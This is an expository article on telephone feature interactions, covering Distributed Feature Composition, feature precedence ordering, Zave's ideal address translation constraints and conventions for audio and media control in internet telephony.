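In either order, the box that has to interpret the flash lacks information held by the other. Special messages could supply it. For example, Call Waiting could send one message towards the telephone when a second call arrived and another when that call ended, and Three-Way Calling would pass on every flash it received between the two. This would work, but both programs would contain code for a particular neighbour, which context independence is meant to avoid. A third feature that used the flash would need its own messages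 and probably changes to both existing boxes.

Zimmer and Atlee accept this kind of dependence when one feature exists to control another, as Cancel Call Waiting does by turning off Call Waiting for the duration of a call. They model this by extending Call Waiting to respond to a signal designed for that purpose. The dependence does little harm because nobody would want Cancel Call Waiting without Call Waiting. Three-Way Calling is useful by itself, so making it depend on Call Waiting does more harm.

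Even designers who can make any two boxes cooperate may not know what result they want. Zave gives the example of Mid-Call Move, which transfers a conversation to another telephone, used together with Call Waiting. Suppose the subscriber is switching between two callers. If the Move box stood between the old telephone and Call Waiting, a move would take both callers to the new telephone, because the box could replace the telephone without disturbing anything beyond it. In the opposite order, only one caller can move, so the designers have to either prohibit a move while there are two callers or move the selected caller and drop the one on hold. Zave doesn't call any of these options correct in itself, and the designers have to choose one and coordinate the features to produce it.

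A designer can avoid settling every such pair separately by fixing the positions of whole groups of features. The patent *Mid-call, multi-party, and multi-device telecommunication features and their interactions*, which shares its title with a 2011 paper by Zave, sorts mid-call features into categories and sets the route between them. An incoming call goes first to a module for features that deal with one incoming call, then to a module for features that handle several calls together.

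### Who chooses the order?

Precedence is part of DFC's specification data, which applies to every subscriber, so the provider's engineers choose one order for everyone. Subscribers can choose which features to have but not where they go in the chain. The programmer of a feature box doesn't need to understand the neighbouring boxes, but whoever declares precedence must still understand what all the features are for.

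For example, putting Voice Mail before Selective Call Forwarding depends on a judgement that an unanswered forwarded call should end in the original subscriber's mailbox. Neither program contains that judgement. In *Secrets of call forwarding*, Zave argues that analysing the human situations that features support can show which behaviour is desirable, even where it seems ambiguous. Her later paper "An experiment in feature engineering" (2003) introduces a method for managing interactions within a small set of forwarding, blocking and messaging features, according to *About Feature Interaction*.

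An engineer can analyse five features this way, but a large telephone system has hundreds. Earlier researchers automated some of the work by testing features two at a time. Zimmer and Atlee's *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features* describes a method by Elfe and colleagues in which a program checks each pair for violations of stated constraints, reverses the order of any pair that fails and tests it again. If both orders fail, the program prompts a person to choose.

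Zimmer and Atlee reduce the number of comparisons by sorting features into categories according to their goals, then ordering the categories, and then ordering the features within each category. If twelve features fall into four categories of three, an exhaustive search has to consider 4! = 24 category orders and 3! = 6 orders within each category, or 48 in all. Without categories, it would have to consider 12! = 479,001,600 orders.

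Zimmer and Atlee collected 352 features from industrial documents and published collections, and sorted 268 of them into 14 categories. The other 84, which were emergency, administrative and end-device features, fell outside their scheme. Some features belonged to two categories. For instance, call forwarding is a *Redirect* feature if it tries to reach the subscriber at another telephone, but a *Delegate* feature if it sends the call to a secretary. They recommend making two copies of such a feature, so each copy can have its own place in the order.

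The category orders were compared against ten principles of correct behaviour. Four were hard principles, which every acceptable order must satisfy. One of these is that a call to or from a blocked number must end. Another is that the system must translate a name or short code into a real address before the call goes out to the network. The other six were soft principles, which an order should satisfy where possible. One of these is that all calls except blocked and delegated ones should be recorded, which puts Return Call before Voice Mail.

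A program then represented each category by one typical feature and simulated calls under different orders. It rejected any order that violated a hard principle and looked for the remaining orders that violated the fewest soft ones. It tested pairs first, which took 12 × 11 = 132 tests for the twelve categories. These tests eliminated so many longer orders that the program had to examine only 399 of the 479,001,600 possible orders of all twelve.

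Zimmer and Atlee then compared the result with an order they had worked out by hand. The two nearly agreed, but the program missed one constraint between *Delegate* and *Filter*, the category for features that deal with misdirected calls. By hand, they had put *Filter* first, so that a call would go to a secretary or voice mail only if it was meant for the subscriber. The program missed this constraint because they had not written it down as a principle. Writing the program had also led them to add principles they had overlooked by hand. Since the same researchers produced both orders, the agreement is better evidence that the program applies the principles correctly than that the principles match what subscribers want.

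The method leaves the order within a category to human experts, because features with the same goal often conflict and no general principle favours one over the other. Many conflicts are of this kind. In Zave's example, Voice Mail and forwarding to a secretary are both *Delegate* features, so an engineer would still have to decide between them. The reduction in running time also depends on keeping the number of categories small. Zimmer (2007), in *Prioritizing Features Through Categorization*, acknowledges that the running time still grows as the factorial of that number and that an expert may need to review the result.

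Sometimes every order violates a hard principle. Zimmer and Atlee say that the designers must then either demote one of the hard principles to a soft one or forbid some combinations of features. Subscribers therefore lose either the guarantee that the principle gave them or the freedom to combine those features.

Different subscribers may also need different orders. One might forward calls from a few important clients and want them to bypass Quiet Time, while another might forward all calls to a bedside telephone and want Quiet Time to screen every caller first. The first needs forwarding before Quiet Time, and the second needs the reverse. A single forwarding box type can't occupy both positions, but the provider could offer two versions and declare a different precedence for each. The engineers would then have one more box type to place among all the others.

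Splitting a feature into separate versions can also supply information that the original lacked. No order of identical forwarding boxes can distinguish the two situations in Zave's example of Alice, Bob and Carol, but Zimmer and Atlee's categories can. When Bob sits at Carol's desk, his forwarding is a *Redirect* feature and should apply to Alice's calls. When Carol is his secretary, it is a *Delegate* feature and should apply only to calls dialled to Bob. But Bob has to choose the right version when he enters Carol's number.

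## Which interactions does the architecture rule out?

DFC prevents some interactions even when engineers misjudge the order of the features. Some can't occur because no feature has the means to cause them, and the router prevents others when it chooses the boxes in a chain. Preventing the rest depends on programmers and subscribers following address rules that Zave published several years after she and Jackson designed DFC.

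### What no feature has the means to do

Suppose Return Call stores the number of the last person who phoned, and a redial feature stores the number the subscriber last dialled. If all features shared one memory, two programmers might both name their variable "last number". An incoming call would then overwrite the number that redial uses, and the subscriber would phone the wrong person. In DFC, the boxes of one feature cannot access another feature's operational data, so the two numbers stay separate even if neither programmer knows about the other's feature.

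This guarantee covers only data that is private to one feature. Later versions let features share the list of a customer's telephones. If one feature could edit that list, it would change where another feature looks for the customer.

DFC also stops features outside a conversation from interfering with it. Only the boxes at the two ends of an internal call can end it, and only a box can join or separate the voice channels at its own ports. A feature with no box in the usage therefore can't disconnect two other boxes, cut another feature out of the chain or connect a stranger to the conversation. Even Emergency Break-In needs a box in the usage before it can interrupt.

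DFC limits which connections a feature can reach but not what the feature does with them, so a box inside the usage can still do harm. If it ends both of its internal calls, as Quiet Time does when a call isn't urgent, it cuts off everyone on either side.

### Forwarding and the features of the new target

Zave's FAQ sheet describes a fault in which Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. Alice calls Bob, and Carol's phone rings anyway, because the system doesn't apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. In DFC, Bob's forwarding box uses the command *update*, so the router adds Carol's Do Not Disturb box to the chain, just as it would if Alice had dialled Carol's number. The programmer of the forwarding box did not have to handle Do Not Disturb.

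The same routing can prevent another fault on the FAQ sheet. Bob subscribes to Three-Way Calling, which works when he dials Alice from his telephone. If he reaches her through Click-to-Dial, a feature that places calls from a web page, he can't add a third person, although he is using the same telephone. A DFC version of Click-to-Dial would phone Bob, phone Alice and connect the two calls. Its call to Bob would go through the router like any other, so the router would include his Three-Way Calling box, as long as the specification data lists this box type in the target zone as well as the source zone.

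These exclusions are weaker than the structural ones because they depend on which command a box uses. A forwarding box could put Carol's number in the target field and use *continue*, which leaves the old routing list in place. The call could then reach Carol's telephone without passing through any of her features. The command *direct* is designed to skip some of them. In the simplified routing in Zave's 2003 talk, a change of target always leads to the new target's features.

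Applying those features is not always right, however. In *Secrets of call forwarding* (1995), which predates DFC, Zave distinguishes follow-me forwarding, which sends calls to a telephone near the subscriber, from delegate forwarding, which sends them to somebody else. Zimmer and Atlee later drew a similar distinction between *Redirect* and *Delegate* features. Zave also splits Do Not Disturb into Do Not Ring, which keeps a particular telephone silent whoever the call is for, and Vacation Protection, which rejects calls meant for a particular subscriber so that the subscriber doesn't return from holiday to a huge pile of messages.

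The table gives her judgement of what should happen when a subscriber forwards calls from one number to another. The last column shows what DFC would need to produce each result.

| Feature and where it applies | Kind of forwarding | Should the call go through? | What produces this in DFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Ring, first number | either | yes | forwarding before Do Not Ring |
| Do Not Ring, second number | either | no | router adds the second number's features |
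| Vacation Protection, first number | delegate | yes | forwarding before Vacation Protection |
| Vacation Protection, first number | follow-me | no | Vacation Protection before forwarding |
| Vacation Protection, second number | delegate | no | router adds the second number's features |
| Vacation Protection, second number | follow-me | yes | no order of these features |

Ordering the features as delegate forwarding, Vacation Protection, follow-me forwarding, and then Do Not Ring gives the right result in every row except the last. In that row, a housesitter forwards her own calls to the house while its owner is away. The owner's Vacation Protection should not affect her calls, but the router adds it to the chain because they are forwarded to the owner's number.

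Zave traces the difficulty to the telephone number, which identifies both a telephone and a subscriber. The second number stands for a telephone in follow-me forwarding and a person in delegate forwarding. The router receives the same digits in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Her later work on addresses removes this ambiguity.

### Addresses as shared variables

DFC's partition of stored data does not cover the setup message. The message's source and target fields travel along the chain, many boxes can change them, and later boxes act on the values they receive. A feature can therefore still overwrite a value that another feature relies on.

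In another example from the FAQ sheet, Bob's forwarding feature sends Alice's call to Carol and replaces Alice's address with Bob's in the source field. The programmer changed the address because Bob is responsible for this part of the call. But Carol's Call Blocking feature then lets the call through even if she has blocked Alice, because the call seems to come from Bob. And if Carol misses the call and uses Call Return, the feature phones Bob's number, and Bob's forwarding sends the call back to Carol.

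DFC can't simply prohibit features from changing addresses. The authentication box for borrowed telephones, for example, has to replace the telephone's address with the customer's. In *Address translation in telecommunication features*, Zave (2004) attributes a wide variety of interactions to address translation and proposes constraints that she calls ideal address translation. Her model generalises DFC, and according to *About Feature Interaction*, the results also apply to other protocols, including those for e-mail.

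### Request chains

In Zave's model, a network connects two devices by building a request chain. Each request contains a source address and a target address. A feature module that receives a request can continue the chain with another request and may translate either address in it. The chain has a source zone and a target zone, which Zave calls regions, but no dialed zone.

An address may have a source module, containing the features that apply when it is the source, and a target module, containing those that apply when it is the target. A device also has an interface module. The router works as follows:

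1. In the source zone, it sends the request to the source module of the current source address. If that module changes the source address, the router looks for the new address's source module. If the module leaves the address alone, or there is no such module, the router goes on to the target zone.
2. In the target zone, it does the same with the target address and target modules.
3. When no target module remains, it sends the request to the target's interface module, or to an error module if the target has none.

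For example, a physician at home phones a hospital's duty pharmacist, who today is Bob. The physician wants to show a professional address instead of the home number.

| Request sent by | Source | Target | Received by |
|---|---|---|---|
| home telephone's interface | home telephone | duty pharmacist | home telephone's source module |
| home telephone's source module | physician | duty pharmacist | physician's source module |
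| physician's source module | physician | duty pharmacist | duty pharmacist's target module |
| duty pharmacist's target module | physician | Bob's telephone | Bob's telephone's target module |
| Bob's telephone's target module | physician | Bob's telephone | Bob's telephone's interface |

The second and fourth rows show the two translations. The home telephone's source module replaces a device with a role, and the duty pharmacist's target module replaces a role with a device.

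### Three constraints

Ideal address translation requires designers to categorise addresses by what they identify, such as a device, person, group or role, and to arrange the categories in a partial order of abstraction. A person is more abstract than the device where that person is located, a group is more abstract than a person who represents it, and a public role is more abstract than a private identity. This ordering gives translation a recognisable purpose in each zone.

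| What the more abstract address identifies | Translation in the source zone | Translation in the target zone |
|---|---|---|
| group | affiliates the caller with the group | finds a representative of the group |
| person who moves between devices | places the person at the calling device | finds the person's current device |
| role | lets the caller assume the role | finds whoever is playing the role |

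Zave's constraints are:

- **Constraint 1**: a target module does not change the source address.
- **Constraint 2s**: if a source module changes the source address, the new address is more abstract than the old one.
- **Constraint 2t**: if a target module changes the target address, the new address is more concrete than the old one.

A source module may also change the target address, as Speed Calling does. Zave stresses in *Ideal Address Translation* that the rules don't require features to cooperate explicitly and that developers can add new features without changing old ones.

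Separate addresses for people and telephones solve the housesitter's problem. She translates her personal address to the address of the owner's telephone. Vacation Protection belongs to the owner's personal address, so the router never adds it to her calls. If the telephone has Do Not Ring, the router adds that feature, which is the result Zave wanted.

They also help with the case of Alice, Bob and Carol, in which the same forwarding settings should have opposite results. When Alice borrows Bob's office, her calls go to the address of Bob's telephone. Bob's forwarding to his secretary belongs to his personal address, so it doesn't affect Alice's calls. Bob no longer has to label his forwarding correctly for her calls to reach her, but Alice has to enter the telephone's address and not his personal address.

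### Why a chain can't go on for ever

In an example on the FAQ sheet, a company offers its office workers a Mobility service. When Alice signs up, the company sets her office number to forward calls to the service. The service consults her settings and forwards each call to wherever she is. If she is in her office, it forwards the call to her office number, which forwards it to the service again.

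DFC's router would not stop this loop. At the office number, the router inserts a forwarding box, which changes the target to the Mobility address and uses *update*. The router then replaces the target zone with Alice's Mobility features, and the Mobility box changes the target back to the office number, so the router inserts another copy of the forwarding box. Each box follows DFC's rules, and the chain grows until the system runs out of boxes or someone hangs up.

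Constraint 2t forbids the step from the office number to the Mobility service. The office number identifies a device and the Mobility address identifies a person, so this translation makes the target more abstract. The constraint allows the step from the Mobility service to the office telephone. To comply, a company could turn the number callers already know into Alice's personal address and give her telephone a new number.

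The same reasoning excludes every such loop. Let L be the largest number of addresses that can stand in a row with each more abstract than the one before. If the addresses are only devices, people and roles in that order, L is 3. Suppose a chain passes through k source modules, which belong to addresses s₁, s₂, …, sₖ. The router goes from one source module to another only if the first has changed the source address, and by constraint 2s the new address is more abstract:

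s₁ < s₂ < … < sₖ

Here < means "is less abstract than". Because this relation is a strict partial order, no address can appear twice, and k can't exceed L. By constraint 2t, the target modules' addresses form a similar row in the opposite direction, so there are at most L target modules too. The router never goes back from the target zone to the source zone, so a chain contains at most 2L feature modules, or six with the three categories. Zave calls this property boundedness.

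The argument depends on the simplified routing. *Distributed Feature Composition* lists a 2003 technical report by Zave, "Ideal connection paths in DFC", that proves many properties of the full algorithm. Boundedness also applies to one chain at a time. Every e-mail reply starts a new chain, so two automatic-reply features could answer each other indefinitely without breaking any of the three constraints.

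The row of addresses also establishes monotonicity, meaning that within each zone the modules of more concrete addresses are closer to the device. A module can rely on this order without information about which other modules are present. In one of Zave's examples, Alice phones a sales group, whose feature chooses Bob. Bob's mobile is off, so his personal Voice Mail answers, although another salesperson would serve Alice better. Monotonicity puts the group's module upstream of Bob's, and Zave suggests that features can use this order to coordinate by passing a token. For instance, the group's module could send a token downstream to show that it will handle a failed call, and any Voice Mail that received it would let the failure signal pass.

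### Who can identify and reach whom

People use addresses to identify one another as well as to make contact. Zave's principle of privacy is that people should be able to hide a private address behind a more public one they also own. Her principle of authenticity is that nobody should be able to pose as the owner of someone else's address. For example, a physician may hide a home number behind a professional address, but a stranger may not pose as the owner of the professional address.

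Source privacy follows from constraints 1 and 2s. Once the home telephone's module has changed the source to the physician's professional address, later source modules can only replace it with a more abstract address, and target modules can't change it at all, so no request downstream will contain the home number as its source. Target privacy is the corresponding property for the person called. If a target module translates one address to another, modules upstream can't observe the new target.

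Features also send addresses in other signals, which could reveal addresses that the requests conceal. AT&T's *Method for address translation in telecommunication features*, a patent on Zave's scheme, therefore adds constraints 3s and 3t. A source module must not send downstream an alternative source address more concrete than its own, and a target module must not send upstream an alternative target address more concrete than its own. The features of the duty pharmacist therefore can't disclose Bob's telephone number, but the features of that telephone can, because a module may reveal its own address.

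Authenticity depends as much on the routing as on the constraints. When a source module puts the physician's professional address in the source field, the router sends the request to the physician's own source module, which can require a password before continuing the chain. If the address has no source module, or its module does not authenticate the user, a stranger can use the address. Constraint 1 prevents anyone from inserting the physician's address in the target zone, where the request would no longer pass through the physician's source module.

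Constraint 1 also provides reversibility: someone who receives a call can reach whoever initiated it by phoning the call's source address. The constraint would have prevented Bob's forwarding feature from replacing Alice's address. Carol's Call Blocking would then have recognised Alice, and Call Return would have phoned her. The return call goes to the most abstract source address, so it can reach the physician at work even if the original call came from home.

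Zave considered a stronger property, reproducibility, under which anyone who called the same entity twice would reach the same representative. Zave gave it up because it conflicts with mobility and would stop a sales group from choosing whoever is free. Without reproducibility, a customer who phones the group again after speaking to Bob may have to explain everything to somebody else.

The constraints don't ensure privacy unless someone has arranged for it. In an example on the FAQ sheet, Bob corresponds with Alice under the address anon@remailer, and a remailer feature forwards her messages to Bob@host2. When he goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply, the reply goes directly from Bob@host2 to Alice, who learns his identity. The constraints allow this because the remailer replaces a more abstract address with a more concrete one, and the reply is a new chain with no translation in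 it.

AT&T's remedy is a source module for Bob@host2 that changes the reply's source to the anonymous address. The remailer's module then checks an identifying key and sends the message to Alice. Constraint 2s allows this translation but doesn't require it, so the leak remains until somebody installs the module.

Target privacy also conflicts with a feature Zave had earlier defended. In 1995 she considered a parent who uses Originating Call Screening to block calls to a certain number. The child's friend forwards his telephone to that number, and the child phones the friend. Zave thought the system should block the call, since the parent distrusts the people at the blocked number. If the parent's only concern were the telephone bill, the call might be acceptable, because the friend's parents would pay for the forwarded part. But screening is upstream of the friend's forwarding, and target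 privacy hides the new target from it, so the parent can't have this protection unless the friend gives up some privacy.

### What happens when somebody breaks the rules

These properties hold only if the modules obey the constraints. Zave lists several reasons why real networks may violate them, including inadequate infrastructure, older features and address mappings, connections to untrusted networks, and unwise optimisations. She suggests working out which properties still hold in a given network, adapting the reasoning, or enforcing the constraints in only one part of the network. She considers the last option worthwhile because even part of a network can have very complex interactions.

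Boundedness shows how such tracing might work. Suppose k translations in a target zone break constraint 2t. They divide the zone into k + 1 stretches in which the target only becomes more concrete, so the zone contains at most (k + 1)L modules. A few violations therefore make the chain longer but still finite. In the office-phone loop, however, the same forwarding setting breaks the constraint each time the call returns to it, so k has no limit, even if the Mobility service and every other feature comply.

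The constraints also prohibit ordinary services. Constraint 2t doesn't allow someone to forward calls from one telephone to another, since neither device is more concrete than the other. Bob can't forward calls from his personal address to Carol's either, even though passing calls to a colleague of equal standing is useful. He would have to give callers an address for his role, which could then translate to Carol. Zave acknowledges one legitimate case in which a constraint is deliberately too strong, but she doesn't name it in her talk.

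She accepted this trade-off, and says she made most of her progress on address translation after she stopped trying to accommodate every legacy system. She calls her principles "proto-requirements" because they are informal and the precise properties refer to request chains. Another architecture might achieve the same goals differently. The proofs show that the constraints produce the stated properties, but her argument that those properties are desirable relies on her examples.

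### By construction or by convention?

An architecture prevents a fault by construction if the fault is impossible in every system that obeys the architecture's rules, whichever features are present. DFC's own rules prevent a feature's private data from being overwritten by another feature, and a usage from being interfered with from outside. The platform can enforce these rules without any information about what the features do.

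DFC rules out the Do Not Disturb interaction partly by construction. The router always adds the new target's features when a box issues the command for this, but the programmer has to choose that command. Zave calls the constraints of ideal address translation "global coordinating conventions", and a DFC system can run without them.

| Fault | What excludes it | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
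| One feature overwrites another's private data | separate data for each feature | a platform that doesn't enforce the separation |
| A feature outside a usage disconnects its boxes | only the boxes at its ends control an internal call | a platform that gives other programs control |
| Forwarding bypasses Do Not Disturb | the router, after *update* | a forwarding box that uses *continue* or *direct* |
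| Forwarding disguises a blocked caller | constraint 1 | one target-zone box that changes the source |
| An office telephone forwards calls in a loop | constraint 2t | one setting that forwards from a device to a person |

A provider could enforce some of these conventions by construction. Constraint 1 is the easiest to enforce, because an analysis of each target-zone box's program could confirm that it copies the source field unchanged. Program analysis wouldn't work for constraint 2t, because a subscriber usually enters the forwarding number long after the box is programmed. The system would need to record every address's category and reject an unsuitable number when the subscriber enters it or when a box tries to use it. Constraints 3s and 3t would need a separate check, because signals pass directly between boxes without going through the router.

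If the system checked every translation against one fixed record, boundedness would hold even if some categories in the record were wrong. The proof requires only that addresses follow a strict order with a limited number of levels. A mistaken category might make the system reject a useful forwarding number, but it couldn't create an endless chain. Privacy would be more vulnerable, because an address wrongly marked as public might replace one that revealed less.

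The FAQ sheet lists thirteen examples of bad interactions. DFC's structure alone excludes none of them, since they all come from features that use their own data and connections as their programmers intended. Routing can prevent two, the bypassed Do Not Disturb and the missing Three-Way Calling. The address constraints forbid two more, the office-phone loop and the disguised caller, and make the remailer and the sales group easier to handle. Putting the features in a suitable order deals with the five-feature example that includes Quiet Time and Parallel Ringing. The other six have causes such as tones in the voice channel, misunderstood signals and two features that keep retrying at the same moment. Zave chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so these counts don't measure how common each kind is.

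## Which interactions remain, and how are they handled?

Four of the six remaining faults on Zave's FAQ sheet involve sounds on the voice channel, one involves a video channel, and one involves two features that keep blocking each other. The sheet also lists eight common causes of feature interaction. DFC can do a good deal about some of them and very little about others.

| Cause | Example | What DFC does about it |
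|---|---|---|
| A feature makes an exception to a more general one | Selective Call Forwarding lets chosen calls bypass Quiet Time | precedence settles it |
| Several features treat the same condition | Voice Mail and forwarding both respond to a busy line | precedence settles it |
| One feature fills a role that another refers to | Bob's Voice Mail answers a call to the sales group | address rules fix the order, but the features must still coordinate |
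| Features share a resource | two features prompt the caller at once | boxes need a further convention |
| A signal has more than one meaning | "#" is a command to two features | nothing, unless designers replace the signal |
| A protocol for two parties serves more than two | one internal call carries signals about two callers | exposes the sharing, but designers must extend the signals |
| Technology changes | Call Waiting puts video on hold as well as voice | separate channels make a correction possible |
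| People have conflicting goals | a caller falsely claims that a call is urgent | nothing |

### Sounds that reach every box

A traveller uses a Credit Card Calling feature to phone her Voice Mail. She presses "#", which many voice-mail servers treat as a command. The Credit Card Calling box also treats "#" as a command, to end the call and start another on the same account.

A signal travels from box to box, and the first box it reaches can absorb it. But a touch tone is a sound, so once the boxes in a chain have joined their voice channels, the tone passes through all of them, and any box that is listening may act on it. Changing the order of the boxes would not prevent this.

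A box can also cause trouble by absorbing a tone instead of passing it on. In another of Zave's examples, a family whose travel plans have changed sets up a conference with N-Way Calling, then adds the travel company. The company's automated system prompts for touch tones, but N-Way Calling absorbs them because participants use tones to mute and unmute themselves. The family can't use the system and probably doesn't know why. Like Credit Card Calling, which acted on a tone meant for another listener, N-Way Calling can't determine which listener a tone is meant for.

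Separate signals for separate commands would remove the ambiguity. Zave considers this problem the only one of her eight causes that internet telephony alleviates. But services could not abandon tones. In her talk *Audio Feature Interactions in Voice-over-IP*, Zave noted that most internet telephone networks were still connected through the ordinary telephone network, which offered no other user interface that developers could extend. People can also use an audio interface without looking at it or touching it.

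### Taking turns on the voice channel

Two features may also try to play voice prompts at the same time. For example, one might play "How may we direct your call?" while another plays a prompt asking whether the call is urgent. Zave (2010), in *Method and Apparatus for Managing Audio Contention in Networks*, gives a convention that prevents this. The request that travels downstream to set up a call acts as a token, and so does the success signal that travels back upstream when somebody answers. A box may use the voice channel for a conversation only while it has the token.

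Each box is in one of five states once it has received a request.

| State | What has happened | What the box may do with sound |
|---|---|---|
| A | it has received a request and has no onward call | talk with the caller |
| B | it has sent a request onward and awaits the outcome | join its two voice channels |
| C | it has received success from downstream but not passed it on | talk with the person called, the caller or both, while keeping them apart |
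| D | it has passed success upstream | join its two voice channels |
| E | it has answered the call itself | talk with the caller |

Suppose a call passes through Collect and then Do Not Disturb. The Collect box starts in state A, where it records the caller's name. It then sends the request onward and enters state B. Do Not Disturb is now in state A and asks whether the call is urgent. If the caller answers yes, Do Not Disturb also sends the request onward, and the telephone rings.

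When somebody answers, the success signal reaches Do Not Disturb, which immediately passes it upstream. When the signal reaches Collect, Collect enters state C, plays the caller's name to the person who answered and asks whether they will pay. If they agree, Collect passes success upstream and joins the voice channels. If they refuse, it ends the onward call and returns to state A, where it can tell the caller about the refusal before sending a failure signal.

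No two features compete, regardless of the length of the chain. If a box is in state A, every box upstream has sent a request and not yet received success. Those boxes are therefore all in state B, with their voice channels joined, and there are no boxes downstream. If a box is in state C, the boxes upstream are again all in state B. The boxes downstream have already sent success, so they have either joined their channels or, in state E, are themselves the other end of the conversation.

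A state C box and a state E box may both be speaking, but to each other. Zave illustrates this with Answer Confirm, a feature for people who use Parallel Ringing. If the subscriber's mobile is switched off, its answering machine may pick up at once, and Parallel Ringing would then stop ringing the other phones. The Answer Confirm box asks whoever answered to press a key, and sends success upstream only if it detects the right tone. An answering machine can't press the key, so that attempt fails and the other phones keep ringing.

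The convention assumes that a box has at most one onward request at a time and sends none after sending success. Parallel Ringing violates the first assumption. Zave treats the Parallel Ringing box as the end of one chain and the beginning of several others. The box itself plays the ringing tone to the caller, and no box on any branch can communicate with the caller until only one branch remains. A Quiet Time box on one of those branches would get no answer to its question, which is another reason to put Quiet Time before Parallel Ringing.

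The convention also restricts speaking more than listening. A box in state B or D may monitor the voice channel as long as it doesn't interfere with the conversation. Zave relies on this in Sequential Find Me, which tries a list of numbers in turn and lets the caller press a key to abandon an attempt. But if a box farther along the chain is asking the caller to press a key, both boxes will receive the tone. The "#" conflict also remains, because the Credit Card Calling box is in state D and listening while the traveller uses her Voice Mail. According to *About Feature Interaction*, Zave's 2007 paper offers a way to eliminate some audio interactions and leaves the others to future work.

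### When sound is mistaken for an answer

Alice is due to join a conference at 2 p.m. and has asked the conference server to phone her personal address. When the server calls, her Find Me feature starts searching for her and plays an announcement asking the caller to wait. The server responds as though a person had answered and prompts for a PIN. Nobody enters one, so the server hangs up before Alice can reach a phone.

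Here the two programs take turns properly. The fault is that the server treats the opening of a voice channel as a successful call. Under Zave's remedy, Find Me may open the channel and play its announcement, but it must not send a success signal until it has found Alice, and the server must not ask for a PIN until it receives that signal.

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), the dominant signalling protocol for internet calls, doesn't distinguish between opening a channel and reporting success when several features are involved. Zave's team therefore added a "preliminary" tag to SIP messages that only open a channel. The tag works only among programs that understand it, so a conference server from another company would presumably still start asking for PINs too early.

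Zave adds the rule that a feature that places another call after the first has succeeded must supply the tones that report the new call's progress. Suppose Carol answers a call from Bob and then uses Three-Way Calling to add Alice. She expects to hear Alice's phone ringing. In an example on the FAQ sheet, Carol's telephone can generate this sound, but some feature or interface discards the signal that should trigger it, because the signal comes after a conversation has begun or travels in an unexpected direction. Carol hears nothing and gives up. Zave's solution was to put a tone generator in the network for cases where SIP doesn't let the telephone produce the sound.

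AT&T used these techniques in its CallVantage internet telephone service. Zave reported that the techniques worked but that the modules were "really difficult to program", because they run concurrently and cannot depend on what the others are doing. Her team hoped to hide that difficulty in a programming language called StratoSIP. *Abstractions for Programming SIP* (2009) presents the language as a way to give SIP programmers the benefits of DFC.

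### Several boxes and one media stream

The original DFC sends voice through the feature boxes, so a box can connect two people by joining the channels at its own ports. On the internet, voice and video usually take the shortest path between the devices, while the signals pass through servers that may be far away. A server connects two people by telling each person's device where to send its sound. Two servers that give instructions independently can undo each other's connections.

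Zave and Cheung, in *Compositional Control of IP Media*, describe an interaction between Call Waiting and a prepaid card. A is talking to B when C phones, using the card. A puts B on hold and talks to C. When C's credit runs out, the Prepaid Card server disconnects C from A and connects C to a voice server that prompts C for more money. A then switches back to B, and Call Waiting instructs C's device to stop sending, so the voice server no longer receives C's audio. When the Prepaid Card server is ready to restore the call, it instructs A's device to send to C, interrupting A's conversation with B.

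Their solution replaces these instructions with goals. Each box has a slot for each medium on each of its signalling connections, and the programmer gives every slot a goal:

- **openSlot**: try to open a media channel;
- **holdSlot**: accept a channel but send and receive nothing;
- **closeSlot**: close the channel;
- **flowLink**: connect two slots so that media can flow between them.

These are goals because the boxes and devices farther along the path may not cooperate. Two endpoints have a voice channel between them if and only if an unbroken chain of signalling connections and flowLinks joins them. In the example, A and C can talk only while Call Waiting links A towards C and Prepaid Card links C towards A.

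| Event | Call Waiting's flowLink | Prepaid Card's flowLink | Who can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puts B on hold and talks to C | A and Prepaid Card | Call Waiting and C | A with C |
| C's credit runs out | A and Prepaid Card | C and the voice server | C with the voice server |
| A switches back to B | A and B | C and the voice server | A with B, C with the voice server |
| C has paid | A and B | Call Waiting and C | A with B |
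| A switches to C | A and Prepaid Card | Call Waiting and C | A with C |

Neither program refers to the other. When C pays, the Prepaid Card box completes its part of the path, but C stays on hold because Call Waiting has not completed the rest. Position again determines priority, because the box nearer A controls what A can hear.

A Click-to-Dial program shows how a developer would use the goals. It starts with openSlot for the phone of the person who clicked. When that channel is flowing, it tries openSlot for the second phone. While the second phone rings, a flowLink connects the first person to a tone generator. When the second phone's channel is flowing, the program replaces that link with one between the two phones so the two people can talk.

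### How the devices receive their instructions

The protocol used to carry out these goals must produce the right connections even when several boxes change their links at once. Each device sends a descriptor containing its internet address, its port and the media formats it can receive, in order of preference. The device at the other end responds with a selector, which identifies the one of those formats it will send. Either device can send a new descriptor at any time, and the two directions of the channel work independently.

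Each box stores the latest descriptor it has received. Suppose A switches to C just as the Prepaid Card box restores C's connection. Call Waiting's latest descriptor from C's side is "no media", so it sends this to A. Meanwhile, the Prepaid Card box sends C's stored descriptor towards Call Waiting, which forwards it to A. A responds to both descriptors, but Call Waiting passes on only the selector that matches the newest one. The same process runs in the opposite direction, and both devices end up with correct information.

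SIP is more vulnerable to this kind of coincidence. A SIP transaction needs exclusive use of the signalling connection in both directions, and if transactions start from both ends at the same time, both fail. Zave and Cheung calculated that switching would take 128 milliseconds with their protocol, whether or not the servers acted simultaneously. With SIP it would take 378 milliseconds normally and 3,560 if the transactions collided. They also implemented their method in SIP, so developers could use it without persuading the industry to change protocols.

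Zave and Cheung proved the protocol and its implementation correct only for paths with no flowLink or with one. They wrote the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system behaves over time. For example, if both ends have openSlot as their goal, the path must keep returning to a state in which both channels are flowing and each end has the other's current descriptor. They then verified these requirements by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach. Longer paths were too large to check, though Zave and Cheung suggested that the smaller cases might supply the steps for a proof by induction. The verification therefore doesn't cover the path between A and C in their own example, which contains two flowLinks.

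Separate slots also help with the video fault on the FAQ sheet. Call Waiting dates from when calls carried only voice, so it interrupts every channel of the person on hold. If a voice-only call arrives during a subscriber's video call, the video should continue while the voice switches to the new call. A Call Waiting box can now hold the voice slot and leave the video linked, but a programmer has to rewrite the feature to do this.

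### Features used during a conversation

Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling both use the flash signal, so they conflict whichever comes first in the chain. The 2011 work on mid-call features addresses a more general problem, that such features turn the chain into a tree. When a second caller joins at a Call Waiting box, designers must decide how many copies of each of the subscriber's other features to create and which calls each copy applies to.

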